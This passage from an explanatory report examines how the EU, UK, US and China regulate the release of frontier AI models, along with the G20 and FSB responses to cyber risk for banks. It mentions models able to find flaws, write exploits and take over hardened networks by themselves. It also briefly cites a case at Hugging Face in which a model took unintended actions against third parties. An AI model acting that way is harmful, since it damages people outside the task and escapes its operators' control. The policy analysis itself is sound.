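Financial authorities could still do some of the work. Central banks could help build a range that imitates a bank or a payment system, which none of the AISI ranges described above does. They also know which operators should be warned first. Finance ministers have more influence than supervisors because they control budgets and sit in cabinet with the ministers responsible for technology and security. Bailey's choice of audience makes more sense if he wants finance ministers to press those colleagues.

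### What the four largest players have in place

The EU, the UK, the US and China differ in what they demand of developers and in whether they can stop a release.

| | Duties on developers of advanced models | Power to block or withdraw a model |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Yes, but developers need no approval before release |
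| UK | None in a dedicated law; AISI tests models by agreement | No dedicated power |
| US | California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents | No dedicated federal power |
| China | Assess and register public services that could influence opinion | Yes, for services offered to the public in China |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to what Bailey describes. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks on it, and protect it against theft. A voluntary code that many developers use to show compliance lists offensive cyber capability among the risks they must assess. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can make a developer restrict or recall a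 model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

However, the Commission would usually act after a model's launch. It can make a company switch off a model running on the company's own servers, but it cannot recover copies people have downloaded. A company could also keep a model out of Europe, and attackers elsewhere could then use it against European banks.

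Britain has one of the best testing institutes, but no law requires developers to use it. In September, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that international principles should come first. That order makes some sense for a country that hosts few of the leading developers, though it also means waiting for others.

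In the United States, California's law has applied since January 2026, but it relies on disclosure and does not let the state stop a release. Members of Congress had put forward three major federal proposals by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none has passed. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

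The proposals differ in how early the government would step in. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so it comes closest to a full release protocol. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also let the government block a dangerous model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards for developers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice an accident like the one at Hugging Face, which a check at release would miss. But most of the draft's measures would not start until 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, about a year after attackers may have an open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra.

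China has required security assessments since 2023 for generative AI services that could influence public opinion, and companies must register these services before offering them to the public. This is formally a stronger check than anything in force in Britain or at federal level in the US, but it deals largely with the content of a model's answers, including on politics, and much less with the model's ability to break into a network. The rules also do not cover a model that a company develops without offering it to the public in China. These limits matter a great deal to banks elsewhere because the best downloadable models are Chinese.

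Bailey's claim that "many jurisdictions" lack protocols therefore looks right, and is perhaps understated. Of the four jurisdictions, only the EU has binding duties aimed at the kind of risk he is worried about, and even there a developer can release a model before any dispute about it is resolved.

International agreements have not filled the gap. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The US, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). An alert after an incident is also less useful to a bank than a warning before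 a model is released.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

### The G20's answer

The ministers and governors who received Bailey's letter finished their meeting in Asheville on 1 September. In the Chair's Statement, the G20 (2026) welcomed investment in AI while recognising the importance of "addressing risks, including potential financial sector and other sector-specific risks". In the same sentence, it mentioned using AI to strengthen cyber resilience. The ministers did not mention frontier models or Bailey's warning, and they made no commitment on how companies release models.

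They came closest to Bailey's language in a passage on growth, where they wrote that economies that embrace AI's "responsible development, adoption, and diffusion" would probably set the pace of global growth. Diffusion means spreading the technology widely, which is almost the opposite of holding a model back. They also named burdensome regulation as an obstacle to growth. They affirmed their support for the FSB and looked forward to its sound practices for AI.

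The meeting did not produce an agreed communiqué because China objected to four of the 17 paragraphs. *Promising Progress from the G20 Finance Ministerial Meeting at Asheville* (Kirton, 2026) lists the objections, which concerned trade imbalances, critical minerals, debt and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. China did not object to the sentence on AI risk in the fifth paragraph or the passage on the FSB in the fifteenth. The dispute with China therefore does not explain the weak wording on AI, which every member present accepted. Kirton counts 41 commitments in the statement, of which one is about AI itself.

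This is weak evidence that Bailey's request was rejected, because his letter came only days before the meeting and officials usually negotiate such texts well in advance. Kirton also suggests that the finance ministers had largely left AI to the G20's innovation ministers, who were meeting nearby in Chapel Hill.

The G20's innovation ministers moved further away from what Bailey wanted. He had asked for global action, but their statement of 2 September called on members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies (G20, 2026). It also encouraged members to promote access to secure and trustworthy models, and affirmed that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs". It did not mention cyberattacks, government testing of models before release, or any power to delay a release.

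Two passages in the ministers' statement could still help a government that wanted a protocol. The ministers supported better "measurement science for AI", and a protocol would need good measurements to identify dangerous models. They also accepted new regulation where a technology raises problems that existing rules cannot address. The release of a model that can take over a hardened network by itself is arguably such a problem, since no bank regulation covers it. But the ministers did not apply the principle to this case, and their statement generally favours faster commercial use.

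### The FSB's work since August

Most of what the FSB has published since the letter continues projects that it had already planned.

By early October the FSB had hosted a roundtable on operational resilience. According to the FSB's *Press* page, the purpose was to explore how public bodies and companies can work together to prepare for and manage major disruptions. The topic closely matches Bailey's request about simultaneous failures, but it was already in the work programme the FSB published in February. The FSB's short notice does not identify any decisions.

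Bailey (2026) wrote to the ministers again before their meeting in Bangkok, in the October *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*. He attached a note on stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. It covers the risks these tokens pose across borders and the data authorities need to monitor them. According to the announcement that Basar reproduces, "safe adoption" of AI will remain an important part of the FSB's agenda in 2027. Adoption refers to banks' use of AI, and the announcement does not repeat the August request about how developers release it.

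The FSB finalised its 12 sound practices on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) presented them as a framework to help financial institutions strengthen AI governance. That description is fair, and it also shows the practices' limits. The June draft, the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), offers a "menu" from which firms can choose according to their size and use of AI. It refers in a footnote to models that can find flaws and write working exploits by themselves.

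The eleventh practice in the draft, the most relevant to Bailey's warning, is for firms to include AI-related cyber scenarios in their tests, share information and, where appropriate, use AI in their own defence. A bank could, for example, rehearse an attack in which a model exploits a flaw on the day the flaw becomes public. The twelfth practice covers AI suppliers, including the danger of depending on too few of them. Both practices would make a bank somewhat safer against attackers who have a frontier model, but neither covers how attackers get access to one.

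Better Markets, an advocacy group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, saw a related limit. Its *Response to Consultation* judged the draft's list of risks comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution", whereas Bailey's main fear is about many institutions at once. According to its *Financial Innovation* page, the FSB has published a summary of the responses alongside the final report.

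The practices may still matter more than their legal status suggests. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) expects them to influence supervisors, and advises banks to compare their own arrangements with the practices and keep a central inventory of the AI they use. Law firms have an interest in this prediction because they sell this kind of advice. But it is plausible, since supervisors often look for a credible list of questions to put to banks, and the FSB's own members helped write this one.

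The FSB's members met again in Basel on 16 and 17 November. They were concerned about the rapid growth of debt used to fund AI investment, which borrowers might struggle to repay if AI earns less than they expect, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026). They also made AI and stablecoins priorities for 2027. The FSB therefore has to divide its time among several AI problems, including the one Bailey called most immediate in August.

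The next opportunity may be better. G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami in mid-December, and Britain holds the presidency in 2027, when Bailey will still be midway through his FSB term. Burnham plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The independent checks could become the testing part of a release protocol. The published outline does not include a power to delay a model's release, and such a power would have little effect unless the US and China accepted it.

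### The case against release controls

Opponents of release controls worry first about lost innovation. The innovation ministers warned that inflexible rules can hold back useful technology. Stability AI, which publishes downloadable models, argued in an older submission that allowing only closed models would reduce the use of AI and its economic benefits. The general point is sound, although the company had an obvious interest in making it. A model that can find flaws in banking software can usually also write software and help with research, so delaying its release delays all of these uses.

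Free competition protects against cyber risk less well than the ministers imply. Customers can judge whether a model suits them, but criminals are customers too, and will choose the model that best suits their purposes. The victims of an attack usually aren't customers of the same provider and have no say in that choice.

The cost of a control depends heavily on its design. Suppose that withholding a model for 60 days costs its users $3 billion in lost benefits, and that a financial crisis set off by a cyberattack would cost $500 billion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such a crisis by more than 0.6 percentage points, which is a large reduction to expect from delaying one model by two months. If the developer instead releases the model on time without its most dangerous cyber abilities, at a cost of $300 million, the reduction has to be only 0.06 points. Nobody can estimate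 these probabilities well, so the cheaper control is much easier to defend.

Delay could also hurt defenders, and a blanket ban on release would deny banks AI tools they need to protect themselves. On 27 August, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, published an open letter urging businesses to use frontier models for their own security while they still had "a limited window". Pinsent Masons' *Frontier AI cyber risk warnings grow louder as GPT-6 Astra is released* also reports that OpenAI planned to subsidise such use. Some signatories sell these models, but the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Bank of England and Treasury gave similar advice in a joint statement, telling firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defences that can match the speed of AI-driven attacks.

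Staged access answers most of this objection because it lets defenders in first, but someone has to decide who counts as a defender. A large American bank will be on any list, while a credit union in Kenya, or the volunteer who maintains a small software library, may not be. If those two get access on the same day as criminals, the protocol mostly protects defenders who are already strong. A public body could at least choose participants by how much harm their failure would cause, whereas a developer may be tempted to favour its best customers.

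The objection about downloadable models is harder to answer. Once a developer has published a model's files, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model in private, and no regulator can recall it. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, strict controls on American companies would delay attackers by only a few months.

A few months can be valuable, though. In the example with 3,000 flaws, defenders who fix 20 a day would remove about 2,400 of them in four months. An open model of similar ability would then find about 600 instead of 3,000, if programmers had not added many new ones. The benefit disappears if defenders don't use the time, and the slow pace of patching this year suggests that many would waste at least part of it.

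A protocol can also cover open models if it applies before a developer decides to publish the files. The EU already does this in part, since its exemptions for open-source models do not cover those that pose systemic risk. But one country that lets its developers publish anything can undo the efforts of all the others. This is the best argument for Bailey's insistence on a global approach. It also makes his request hard to meet, because the governments that matter most have shown the least interest in a common rule.

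Governments that dislike approvals could rely on liability instead. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as in the Hugging Face case. This would give developers a reason to test more carefully. But a company cannot pay for a financial crisis that costs more than the company is worth. The draft as described covers unintended actions by models, whereas Bailey is mainly worried about attackers who use them on purpose.
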